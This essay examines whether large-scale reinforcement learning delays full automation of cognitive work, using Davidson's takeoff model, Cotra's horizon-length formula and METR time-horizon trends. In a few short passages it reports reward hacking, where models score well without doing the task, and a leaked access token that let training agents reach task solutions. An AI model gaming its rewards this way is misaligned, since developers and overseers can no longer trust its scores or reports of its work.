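# Is large-scale reinforcement learning a separate bottleneck for full automation of cognitive work?

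## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and full automation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gain their abilities in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

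Forecasters disagree about how much reinforcement learning (RL) it will take to automate cognitive work. Some expect larger pretraining runs, with a modest amount of RL on top, to be enough for all of it. Others expect that approach to cover many tasks but think the hardest ones, such as running a research project for months, will require RL on a far larger scale. The two groups can agree on the year in which AI could take over a fifth of cognitive work and still disagree about when it could take over the rest. If the remaining tasks need a hundred times more computing power, full automation has to wait until developers have that much. RL would then be a separate bottleneck, meaning a requirement that can delay full automation even when pretraining has gone far enough.

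### The two stages of training

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the making of a current model in unusual detail. The team's largest model has about 375 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. At every position in the text, the model gives each of the roughly 250,000 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and training changes the parameters slightly to lower that loss. Pretraining gave the model most of its knowledge and used most of the compute.

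The team then trained the model on a further 1.9 trillion tokens, with the same objective but more carefully chosen material: long documents, worked reasoning, and records of AI agents using tools. After that, it began RL, spending 4.7 days training five specialist copies in parallel, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It merged the five into one model by combining their parameters, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations.

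### One coding task from start to finish

RL needs environments, each made up of a task, a setting for the model to act in, and a way to score the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, and they give a simple example. The setting is a software repository at a point in its history where some tests fail. The task, given in a prompt, is to fix the bug, and a grader runs the tests. Because a program checks the result, this is RL with verifiable rewards.

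A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes rollouts for Composer 2, Cursor's coding model. The model uses tools to open files, search the codebase, edit code and run commands, and it receives the output of each action before choosing the next. A fix can take anywhere from a few tool calls to hundreds, depending on its difficulty. The score depends on the final state of the codebase. The simplest reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, while Cursor's covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice.

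A single score gives little guidance, because nothing shows whether it was good or bad for that task. Trainers therefore run the same task several times from the same starting point. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 16 attempts per question for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it made by applying RL directly to a pretrained one. The K2 Team used between 8 and 128. Both then gave every rollout an "advantage", which measures how it did against the rest of its group:

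advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts fix the bug. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The update makes the tokens that the model wrote in the four successes more likely, and those in the twelve failures less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It excludes text from the tools, such as error messages. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a success has a larger effect on the update when successes are rare. Cursor does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates trivial differences when all the attempts are equally correct. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

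If all sixteen rollouts pass, or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however much compute the attempts used. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This kind of RL can make a model reliable only at tasks it can already do occasionally. The first successes usually come from pretraining or from practice on easier tasks.

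That makes it somewhat unclear whether RL is a separate bottleneck. The Cursor team further pretrained a smaller model on three different amounts of code, then gave each version the same RL run. Versions that predicted code better before RL earned more reward after it. Three versions of one model are weak evidence, but the result is in the expected direction, and it means that better pretraining can make a given amount of RL more effective. RL also contributes to later training, because developers turn successful rollouts into text that later models learn to predict. A strict claim that RL is a bottleneck has to hold after accounting for both effects.

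### Feedback per token and feedback per attempt

Pretraining and reinforcement learning differ most in how often the model gets feedback. Pretraining supplies a target at every token, so the largest K2-Horizon model had about 15 trillion targets. In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received scores for about 5.3 million answers, over 10,400 updates with 512 answers each. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in training up to 65,536. DeepSeek scored the correctness of the final answer and its format, but not the reasoning in between.

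Thousands of tokens therefore shared a single reward. In the coding example, a model might find the bug at once and then break something else while tidying up. The rollout fails, and the update discourages the steps that found the bug along with the ones that caused the failure. Such errors tend to average out over many rollouts, since useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, but the additional rollouts require compute.

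Longer tasks make this worse. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay in the model-training newsletter Interconnects, estimates that answers in RL on maths and code take 10,000 to 100,000 tokens each, while the harder problems that people hope to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the signal also weakens when a model operates a computer for hours, because a task with ten times as many steps still gives only one reward at the end.

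Sparse feedback can still measure the desired skill. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what the writer of a text put next, and a model can become very good at that without becoming good at fixing bugs. A test suite measures bug fixing directly, or comes close to doing so. Graders can also give more information than pass or fail. For knowledge work, the K2 Team used another language model to inspect the finished files and give partial credit, although each rollout still ended with a single score.

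### What early and full automation mean

The terms for comparing these requirements come largely from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. Runs differ so much in size that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Algorithms also improve, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a fixed year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms, in which case a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would count as 10^27.

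A training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do a given share of cognitive tasks. Davidson counts any part of a job as cognitive if a person could in principle do it remotely or if the human brain does it, so the thinking in a plumber's work is included. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. Early automation means AI that could readily do 20% of these tasks, and full automation means AI that could readily do virtually all of them. He says the 20% figure is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the economy might already have been transformed.

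"Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and rearranging their work so that the AI can take over the task, and that they could do so within a year if they made it one of their priorities. An impressive demonstration that would need five years of custom engineering doesn't qualify, but software that every firm could profitably adopt within months does, even if no firm has adopted it yet. The definitions therefore concern when AI could do the work, and the actual replacement of workers may come later. Davidson adds the condition that there be enough chips to run a copy of the AI for every worker it would replace.

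Davidson guessed that the effective FLOP gap, the difference between the two training requirements, is about four orders of magnitude. One form of the dispute is whether RL widens this gap.

### Three ways RL could delay full automation

Reinforcement learning on long tasks could require more compute than developers can afford, because each task needs many long rollouts and each rollout yields only one score. Sixteen attempts of 100 million tokens each, for example, would use 1.6 billion generated tokens to produce sixteen scores. A forecast based on effective compute can represent this directly by raising the training requirement for full automation without changing the one for early automation.

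Until recently, RL used nowhere near that much compute. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts that at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. At that share, a developer could increase RL tenfold and still use less compute for it than for pretraining. Developers have since scaled RL up a great deal, and it cannot grow by many more factors of ten while staying small relative to pretraining.

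Chips are of little use for RL without suitable tasks to train on. Barber and Denain found that tasks typically sold for $200 to $2,000 each and that prices of $20,000 were rare. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of a discussion among industry analysts, reports that by July 2026 good software-engineering tasks were selling for more than $10,000 and the labs' data budgets for the year were set to exceed $10 billion. Money is perhaps the smaller problem, since Barber and Denain's interviewees complained more about quality control, and most of all about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

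The K2 Team placed a GitHub access token in the sandboxes where its agents worked, to get past a limit on requests. By an oversight, the token also opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. A leak like that is easy to fix once somebody notices it. It is harder to write a grader that a model cannot fool for work such as business strategy or original research, and more compute does not obviously solve that problem. Davidson's model omits data and environments, which he notes could bias the result in either direction, depending on how fast their supply can grow.

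Some tasks take a long time to produce a result, and RL cannot learn from that result until it arrives. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. Each round gathered 8,192 answers, enough for 16 updates. If every attempt took a week, 650 rounds in sequence would last twelve and a half years. More chips would allow more attempts in each round but would not make any attempt shorter.

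Engineers can recover part of the loss. Chips stand idle when a batch has to wait for its slowest member, and *APRIL* (2025) reports up to 44% more throughput from ending a round once enough answers are in and finishing the incomplete ones later. The K2 Team dropped rounds entirely for its agentic tasks. Its system keeps generating attempts during training and accepts those that began up to five model versions earlier. Such methods keep the hardware busy, but the model still can't learn from the result of a week-long task until a week after the task began. Faster chips help when the delay comes from the model generating text, but much less when it comes from the outside world. Patel and AJ point to biology and semiconductor manufacturing, where the physical process limits how fast anyone can run an experiment and check it.

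The twelve-year figure assumes that a model has to practise week-long tasks to become good at them, and that it needs as many rounds as R1-Zero did. Neither assumption is certain. Interconnects suggests that OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that spends many steps gathering material for a report, probably became able to carry out that long task through RL on the shorter tasks that make it up. If skill at short tasks adds up to skill at long ones, all three bottlenecks ease, because the rollouts are shorter, the graders are easier to write, and the results come back sooner.

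## The case that reinforcement learning is a separate and costly requirement

When Davidson published his forecast in 2023, language models learned almost entirely from text, so he had to estimate how much compute RL would need from game-playing systems. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives two reasons to expect that RL would need a lot: RL systems had used far more compute than language models of the same size, and tasks with slow feedback should need more training than tasks with fast feedback. The comparison with game-playing systems now looks weak. The argument about slow feedback has held up better, though the extra compute needed is probably much smaller than the original arithmetic suggests.

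### AlphaStar and GPT-1

AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had 117 million parameters and took about 10^19 FLOP. AlphaStar therefore used some 20,000 times as much compute, though the two were similar in size. Davidson thinks RL systems generally take several orders of magnitude more compute than language models of similar size.

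As a hypothetical example, suppose language models of a certain size can handle customer service, but only RL systems of about that size can run a company. Training a system to run a company would then take over 10,000 times as much compute as training one for customer service. That is an effective FLOP gap of more than four OOMs, before counting any need for a larger model.

The evidence for a general pattern is thin. Davidson read AlphaStar's compute off a published chart and suggested checking the pattern against XLand, another DeepMind project, but did not do so himself. He also names causes of AlphaStar's extra compute that would not apply to every use of RL. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league, with many versions of the agent playing one another, and the training data was noisier than text. StarCraft games are also long, so an early decision can take many minutes to help or hurt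 the player. Part of AlphaStar's extra compute therefore comes from slow feedback, which Davidson treats as a separate argument.

### Horizon length as a multiplier

The argument about feedback goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. Cotra's key quantity is horizon length, which is how much experience a model must process before it is clear whether a change to the model helped or hurt. A model that predicts text gets this feedback from the next token, but if a model runs a business, a change in how it hires people might take a year to show up in the accounts. Rare or noisy rewards also lengthen the horizon, according to the definition that AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes from Cotra, because it takes more experience to distinguish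 an improvement from luck.

Cotra estimates the cost of training as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

A model with P parameters needs K × P^α separate pieces of experience, where K and α are constants. The horizon length, H, is how long each piece lasts in seconds of the model's own experience. F is the number of operations the model performs in each of those seconds.

Her example is a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes that it has about 3 billion parameters, performs 10^11 operations per second and needs an hour of play before anyone can judge how well it is learning. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion hour-long pieces of experience. The total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. If one second of play were enough to judge it, the cost under the same formula would be about $60,000.

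The training requirement is proportional to the horizon, H. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the requirement by 31.5 million, or 7.5 orders of magnitude, even if the model stays the same size.

Cotra expected short horizons to be enough to automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of economically valuable labour, including customer calls and routine coding. She thought a model that could replace almost any worker would be harder to train, because it would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as a person does. She guessed that natural selection gave animals this ability over generations lasting months or years, and that training a model to have it might require horizons of a similar length. If she is right, going from early to full automation means going from short to long horizons, and the whole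 multiplier applies to that step.

Her median estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI depends heavily on the typical horizon length. It is about 10^31 FLOP for a horizon of 32 seconds, 3 × 10^34 for about nine hours, and 10^38 for a year. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

No model would train only on year-long tasks, so Cotra considers what happens if only a small share of the experience has to be that long. If 1% of the pieces of experience last a year and the rest last a second, the average is still more than three and a half days, which is 5.5 orders of magnitude above one second. The long tasks account for most of the total training time unless they are extremely rare.

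Cotra considers a mix of training tasks in which a fixed fraction of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to tasks of about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. A forecaster who can't measure the fraction could therefore reach very different estimates.

She also gives practical reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for its consequences, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-term behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 system looked only about two minutes ahead in games that lasted around twenty minutes. Its strategy over the whole game was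 mediocre, and it beat human players largely through its skill in fast fights.

### How Davidson weighed the arguments

Davidson thought the gap would be smaller than 7.5 OOMs, because he expected the AI behind early automation to need horizons longer than a second and developers to train the AI behind full automation with horizons shorter than a year. Going from ten seconds to one month, for example, adds a little over five OOMs. He also gave the argument a low weight, because he doubted how useful the idea of horizon length was and did not know whether horizons would differ much between the two kinds of AI. His main evidence on the size of the gap, with the weight he gave each item from 1 to 5, was as follows.

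| Evidence | Gap it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in training cost between domains, including RL against language models | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5 | 4 |
| Practical difficulty of automating only part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |
| Gains from more compute within one domain | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
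| Animal brain size | About 3 OOMs | 2 |

He also considered how much compute full automation could need in total and what AI could already do, both of which limit the size of the gap. From all this he guessed that the gap was about four OOMs, though neither one nor eight would have surprised him. If full automation needed 10^38 FLOP or more, he would put the gap at five or six OOMs, because a requirement that large would suggest that long horizons were unavoidable.

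In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer thought that this method understated the gap, because several of the figures are lower bounds and should be combined by taking the largest, not the average. The reviewer also thought that the RL penalty might come on top of other differences. Davidson had used a projection of how language models would improve on a set of benchmarks, in which the first benchmark passed a score of 90% four or five OOMs before the last. If RL tasks vary in difficulty as much as language tasks do, and every RL task also requires an extra four OOMs, then the easiest language task and the hardest RL task are more than eight OOMs apart. The reviewer adds that this matters only if the tasks at both ends are worth money.

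Not all the figures in the sum are independent. Davidson warns that AlphaStar's extra compute partly reflects its longer horizon, so adding four OOMs for RL and another five for long horizons counts some of the same compute twice. The reviewer's sum avoids that mistake but still relies on AlphaStar for half its total. The reviewer also did not expect slow progress overall, writing that a new trick in prompting or model design might bring full automation within a few years, and that a compute-based model would not capture this.

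### What pretraining does to the AlphaStar comparison

AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft, first by imitating recorded human games and then through RL. Developers now start RL from language models that, because of pretraining, already succeed occasionally at a wide range of tasks.

For R1-Zero, RL cost 3.75% as much as pretraining, whereas the AlphaStar comparison would suggest a factor of 10,000 or more. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and the tasks that delay full automation may be very different from the short, checkable questions R1-Zero was trained on. But R1-Zero does rule out the simple version of the argument, in which any task that needs RL costs 10,000 times as much as one that doesn't.

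Another weakness of the original comparison is that it matches the two models by size and ignores what they could do. GPT-1 could do almost no useful work, while AlphaStar could beat nearly every human player of a difficult game. Compute also depends on how long developers choose to train. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. A model the size of GPT-1 would therefore need about 10^22 FLOP to train on the 15.1 trillion tokens that the K2 Team used for its largest model. That is 1,000 times what GPT-1 used and about a twentieth of what AlphaStar used, without any RL. Much of the gap in the original comparison may exist because OpenAI stopped training GPT-1 early.

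Cotra had already described a view on which pretraining to predict text gives a model concepts that it can apply to many other skills, and a little further training is enough to bring it to human level. She began her research more sympathetic to the opposite view, that long-horizon training would account for most of the cost, and ended it very uncertain. R1-Zero supports the first view for short, checkable tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks that take months.

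### Experiments on horizon length

The best direct evidence on how training cost grows with horizon length comes from small models that had no pretraining. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained models of many sizes on three kinds of task: simple video games from a collection called Procgen, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a toy exercise in labelling handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Game scores rise unevenly with skill, so they measured performance by the least compute with which a model of any size could reach the same score. Calling that quantity I, they found that

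I^(−β) = (N_c ÷ N)^(α_N) + (E_c ÷ E)^(α_E)

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. Language models follow a law of the same form.

The best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between about 0.4 and 0.8 on every task. Estimates for language models, 0.5 and 0.73, fall in the same range. The amount of training needed varied far more between tasks. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. This difference matters to forecasters because if RL had improved more slowly with scale, its disadvantage would have kept growing as models grew. The results look more like a fixed multiplier on training that depends on the task, which is how Cotra and Davidson treat it. Hilton and colleagues caution that their exponents are imprecise,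 but a factor of 2,000 is too large for that imprecision to explain.

The digits also allowed a controlled test of horizon length. At each step the model sees a digit, labels it and gets a reward of 1 or 0 straight away, so the task involves no delay. Hilton and colleagues made the learning algorithm behave as if there were one, by having it credit each reward to earlier labels as well as to the current label. They varied how far back the credit went, from 1 step to 256, and counted the interactions that each model needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts came close to a straight line:

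interactions needed = a + b × h

Here h is the horizon in steps, a is the amount of training that doesn't depend on the horizon, and b is the extra training each additional step requires. In theory, the relationship is linear because crediting irrelevant actions adds noise to every update. This noise grows with h, so the trainer has to average over more examples to remove it.

Cotra's formula has no a, so doubling the horizon always doubles the training requirement. In the experiment, that happens only once b × h is much larger than a. Including a could greatly reduce the estimated effect of a longer horizon. As an illustration, suppose a equals b × h for a one-day horizon. Going from one second to one year would then multiply the training requirement by about 366, or 2.6 OOMs, where Cotra's formula gives 7.5 OOMs. Nobody knows what a is for running a research project, and Hilton and colleagues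 say it is unclear whether a becomes negligible in any realistic task.

Other features of the experiment make long-horizon tasks appear to need less training than they do. Each digit is independent of the last, so the model never has to explore or wait for a rare success. Cotra's horizon length covers rare and noisy rewards as well as delay, but Hilton and colleagues tested only the delay. They trained every model from scratch. For Dota 2, they estimated that even an infinitely large model would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same skill, but they expected pretraining to narrow that difference.

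A modern model's total training compute also combines a fixed amount for pretraining with an amount for RL that can grow with task length. R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. If RL compute rises in proportion to task length, tasks 27 times as long would bring it level with pretraining, and tasks 1,000 times as long would raise the total about 37-fold, or 1.6 OOMs. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in length would add almost a full OOM, because pretraining would be a small part of the total. The calculation assumes that the model needs the same number of attempts at long tasks as at short ones, so it underestimates RL compute if the model succeeds less often at long tasks.

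Recent experiments with language models suggest that long tasks cause problems beyond the compute needed for each attempt. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) tested various limits on the number of steps per attempt while training models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. A fixed limit of 50 steps helped on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out errands across several simulated apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. Adjusting the limit during training reduced the tokens used per update by a quarter when usage was highest and by about a tenth near the end. These savings are helpful but small compared with the orders of magnitude at stake.

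*Long-MDR* (2026), a study of agents that research questions using text and images, offers an explanation for the instability. A model that hasn't yet learned to search well gains little from extra turns, because they mostly prolong attempts that are already failing. The researchers therefore allow few turns at first and raise the limit to 75 as the model improves. In a trial that allowed 75 turns from the start, results on held-out questions got worse as training went on. That trial used distillation, where a model learns from another model's outputs, so it supports the point about RL only indirectly.

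A bigger saving may come from better scoring. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), models that received a single score at the end could learn from only about 0.2% of their attempts. A method that gives more detailed credit raised the share to about 95%, nearly 500 times as many usable attempts, although an attempt that earns partial credit may teach less than a complete success. This kind of improvement could shrink horizon length itself, since feedback no longer has to wait until the end. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the training attempts ran to only 4,000 or 8,000 tokens.

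Training on short tasks would be the cheapest approach, but it does not automatically produce skill at longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on demonstrations of four-step tasks until it completed them perfectly. The model then succeeded at a quarter of the eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Training directly on the longer tasks produced better results. The experiment used supervised training rather than RL, and larger models may well generalise better, so the result is only a reason not to assume that short skills add up to longer ones.

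None of these studies measured how much more compute a month-long task needs than an hour-long one, which a forecast would require. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the field, leaves open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. It also warns that with detailed scoring, a model can appear to improve more than it has if the training scores and later tests share the same assumptions about what counts as progress.

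### METR's time horizon

Horizon length, which describes how slowly a model gets useful feedback in training, is easily confused with the time horizon tracked by the research organisation METR. METR's measure describes what a finished model can do. It is the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose a programming task takes a person eight hours and an AI twenty minutes, and has tests that run in seconds. METR's measure would count it as an eight-hour task, but in training the model would have its score after twenty minutes.

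The number of steps an AI takes is different again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record of activity may only show that the agent was struggling. In its example, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two had any external effect. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

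According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 (a little over threefold growth per year) and about every four months since 2024 (eightfold per year). During the faster period, developers began to use RL heavily on language models and to train them on longer tasks. If longer tasks made training much more expensive, one would expect progress to have slowed.

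METR suggested that RL caused the acceleration. In a passage quoted by AI Futures Project, it said that researchers had begun training models to act as agents by rewarding them for results, and that this could keep growth above the old trend. It also said that the gain might be a one-time boost from easy improvements, followed by slower growth, and the data so far fit both possibilities.

Compute was also rising over the same years, which weakens the case against the horizon argument. The argument predicts that longer tasks require more compute, so it is consistent with developers using more compute and reaching longer tasks. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, observe that the time horizon and training compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, slower growth in compute would mean slower growth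 in the time horizon.

The time horizon can also rise quickly without any training on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* shows how small gains in accuracy at each step compound over many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

L = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. At 99.9% accuracy, that length rises to 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the tasks about ten times longer, and a model could make that improvement by practising only short tasks. This calculation is too simple, because real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, but it shows that a growing time horizon doesn't imply that training on long tasks is inexpensive. In experiments that gave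 models the plan and knowledge they needed, larger models could carry out many more turns correctly.

METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks, which tend to have clear instructions and results that a program can check, the conditions in which RL works best. Expressing the trend in hours of human work also makes the comparison with people look more reliable than it is. By METR's formal definition, the human participants had a time horizon of only about an hour, apparently because they gave up on long tasks that paid little. AI Futures Project reports that one of its forecasters, asked what time horizon would match the best human programmers, gave a range that reached 1,200 years. He went that high because he doubted that a score on METR's tasks would translate directly into real work.

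### Why longer training tasks have not slowed progress

Goedecke's 2026 blog essay *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* discusses the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of the puzzle. If harder tasks take more compute per attempt, each new generation of models should be slower to train, yet progress has not obviously slowed.

One of Goedecke's explanations is that developers waste less compute than they used to. He repeats a story that the first GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a format that was too imprecise, and he suggests that fixing such errors could outweigh the extra compute that long tasks require. This is plausible, though he gives no figures. It also doesn't refute the horizon argument, because greater efficiency counts as growth in effective compute. It helps developers reach the required amount sooner but doesn't reduce that amount. According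 to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute has grown faster than Cotra or Davidson expected, and that growth alone could hide a large extra compute requirement for RL.

Goedecke also doubts that anyone can tell whether progress has slowed. You can easily see that a model is less capable than you are, because you can spot its mistakes, but it is much harder to tell how far a model has surpassed you. This is a fair objection to impressions formed by chatting with a model, but it applies less to METR's measure, which depends on whether the model completed the task.

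He suggests that models have improved at long tasks through traits other than intelligence, such as persistence, better working memory and familiarity with the tools. When researchers at Apple asked models to solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which can take hundreds of moves, he noticed that many of the failures came from models declining to try. He suspects that training on increasingly long attempts taught later models that they could finish. If so, some of the ability to do long tasks can be learned with little training, which is what Cotra meant when she wrote that long-term behaviour might need few examples. However, persistence would not be enough to run a good research project, and the improvement from no longer giving up can't be repeated.

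Goedecke's essay leaves out a more ordinary explanation. Goedecke notes that companies cannot build ten or a hundred times as many data centres at short notice, but they didn't need to. RL started from such a small share of training compute that raising it to the level of pretraining would less than double the total. That increase would be enough to train on tasks 27 times as long.

Developers can make that move only once. When RL already takes as much compute as pretraining, training on longer tasks will require more total compute, greater efficiency or scoring methods that extract more information from each attempt. If the time horizon still doubled every four months under those conditions, that would be strong evidence against a large horizon penalty. A return to the older pace would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect either a large penalty or the end of the easy gains from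 training agents.

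## How the assumption moves a forecast of full automation

The delay from an extra RL requirement depends on how quickly developers' effective compute is growing. In the simplest calculation, the delay is the extra compute required divided by the yearly growth in compute, both measured in orders of magnitude. If effective compute rises tenfold every two years, a requirement ten times larger adds two years. Davidson built this reasoning into his Full Takeoff Model, which simulates spending, chips and algorithms as AI takes over more of the economy's work. The simple calculation shows how a forecaster can move the date of full automation by many years without moving the date of early automation, though only under conditions that may not hold.

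### From requirements to years

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^32 FLOP to train AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can do all of them. The difference between them is his four-OOM gap. The time needed to cross it is

years = gap in OOMs ÷ growth of effective compute in OOMs per year

The effective compute of the largest training run is the money spent on it, times the operations each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. Because these multiply, their growth rates add. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, they grow at continuous rates of 30%, 40% and 40% a year, which add up to 110% a year, or about half an order of magnitude. A gap of six orders of magnitude would then take about 13 years.

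For his own forecast, Davidson expected growth of about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year at first, while developers devoted a rising share of the world's AI chips to a single run. Once that share could rise no further, he expected growth to fall to about 0.4 OOMs a year. He used 0.5 as the average, so a gap of four OOMs would take eight years to close.

That pace now looks slow, at least for the next few years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025. That is 0.6 OOMs a year from compute alone. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the total would be about 1.1 OOMs a year.

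### Moving one date and not the other

The following examples use round numbers for illustration and are not Davidson's results. Suppose early automation arrives in 2030, when the largest training run reaches 10^32 FLOP, and effective compute then grows by half an order of magnitude a year. If full automation needs 10^36 FLOP, it arrives in 2038.

Now suppose the remaining tasks need so much RL that full automation requires 10^40 FLOP, four OOMs more than before. The AlphaStar comparison suggested a penalty of roughly that size. The gap is now eight OOMs and takes 16 years to cross, so full automation arrives in 2046. Early automation still arrives in 2030, because that estimate doesn't depend on what the harder tasks need.

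The same arithmetic works in reverse. A forecaster who expected full automation in 2046 and then decides that RL on this scale is unnecessary should move the date eight years earlier, to 2038, even though they have not seen AI improve any faster or changed their view about 2030.

A new estimate of growth, by contrast, moves both dates. Suppose that in 2026 the largest run is still two OOMs short of early automation, and full automation needs another four. If growth is 0.5 OOMs a year, early automation arrives in 2030 and full automation in 2038. If growth is 1.0, they arrive in 2028 and 2032. So when a forecaster moves only the later date, the likely reason is a new estimate of the gap, and when both dates move, the reason is more likely to be a new estimate of growth or of the requirement for early tasks.

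The growth rate also determines how much the RL assumption matters. The table gives the delay in years for three sizes of extra requirement. The smallest, 1.6 OOMs, is the increase calculated earlier for a model like R1-Zero if its RL tasks became 1,000 times longer. The largest, 7.5 OOMs, comes from applying Cotra's formula to a horizon that grows from a second to a year. The slowest growth rate is the one the *Takeoff speeds report* derives from Cotra's projections for the period after spending levels off.

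| Extra requirement | Growth of 0.26 OOMs a year | Growth of 0.5 | Growth of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 OOMs | 6.2 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 OOMs | 15 years | 8 years | 3.6 years |
| 7.5 OOMs | 29 years | 15 years | 6.8 years |

Two people can therefore agree that RL adds four OOMs and disagree by more than a decade about the delay.

A constant growth rate probably understates the delay. In Davidson's forecast, the fast early growth comes from giving a larger share of the world's chips to one run, and developers will have finished raising that share before they reach the extra requirement. If growth then slows to 0.4 OOMs a year, four more OOMs take ten years instead of eight. But Davidson also expected chips to improve faster as research money accumulated, which would offset part of the added delay.

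### Which tasks need the extra compute

The examples above assume that AI does none of the work of improving AI. In Davidson's more detailed simulation of investment, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about 12 years to cross. Letting AI also do part of the research and production cuts this to about five years, a speed-up he puts at roughly 2.5 times.

The speed-up occurs because people can concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do yet. If AI can do a share x of the tasks, the same number of people can do 1 ÷ (1 − x) times as much of the rest. When AI can do half the tasks, output at least doubles, and Davidson thinks it could rise as much as eightfold if there are far more AI workers than there were human ones. The same applies to research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster during the crossing.

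A rough calculation gives the same figure of 2.5. If effective compute grows 1 ÷ (1 − x) times as fast when AI can do a share x of the work, each part of the crossing takes (1 − x) times as long as it otherwise would. If x also rises steadily from 20% to 100% across the gap, (1 − x) averages 0.4, so the eight-year crossing shrinks to 3.2 years.

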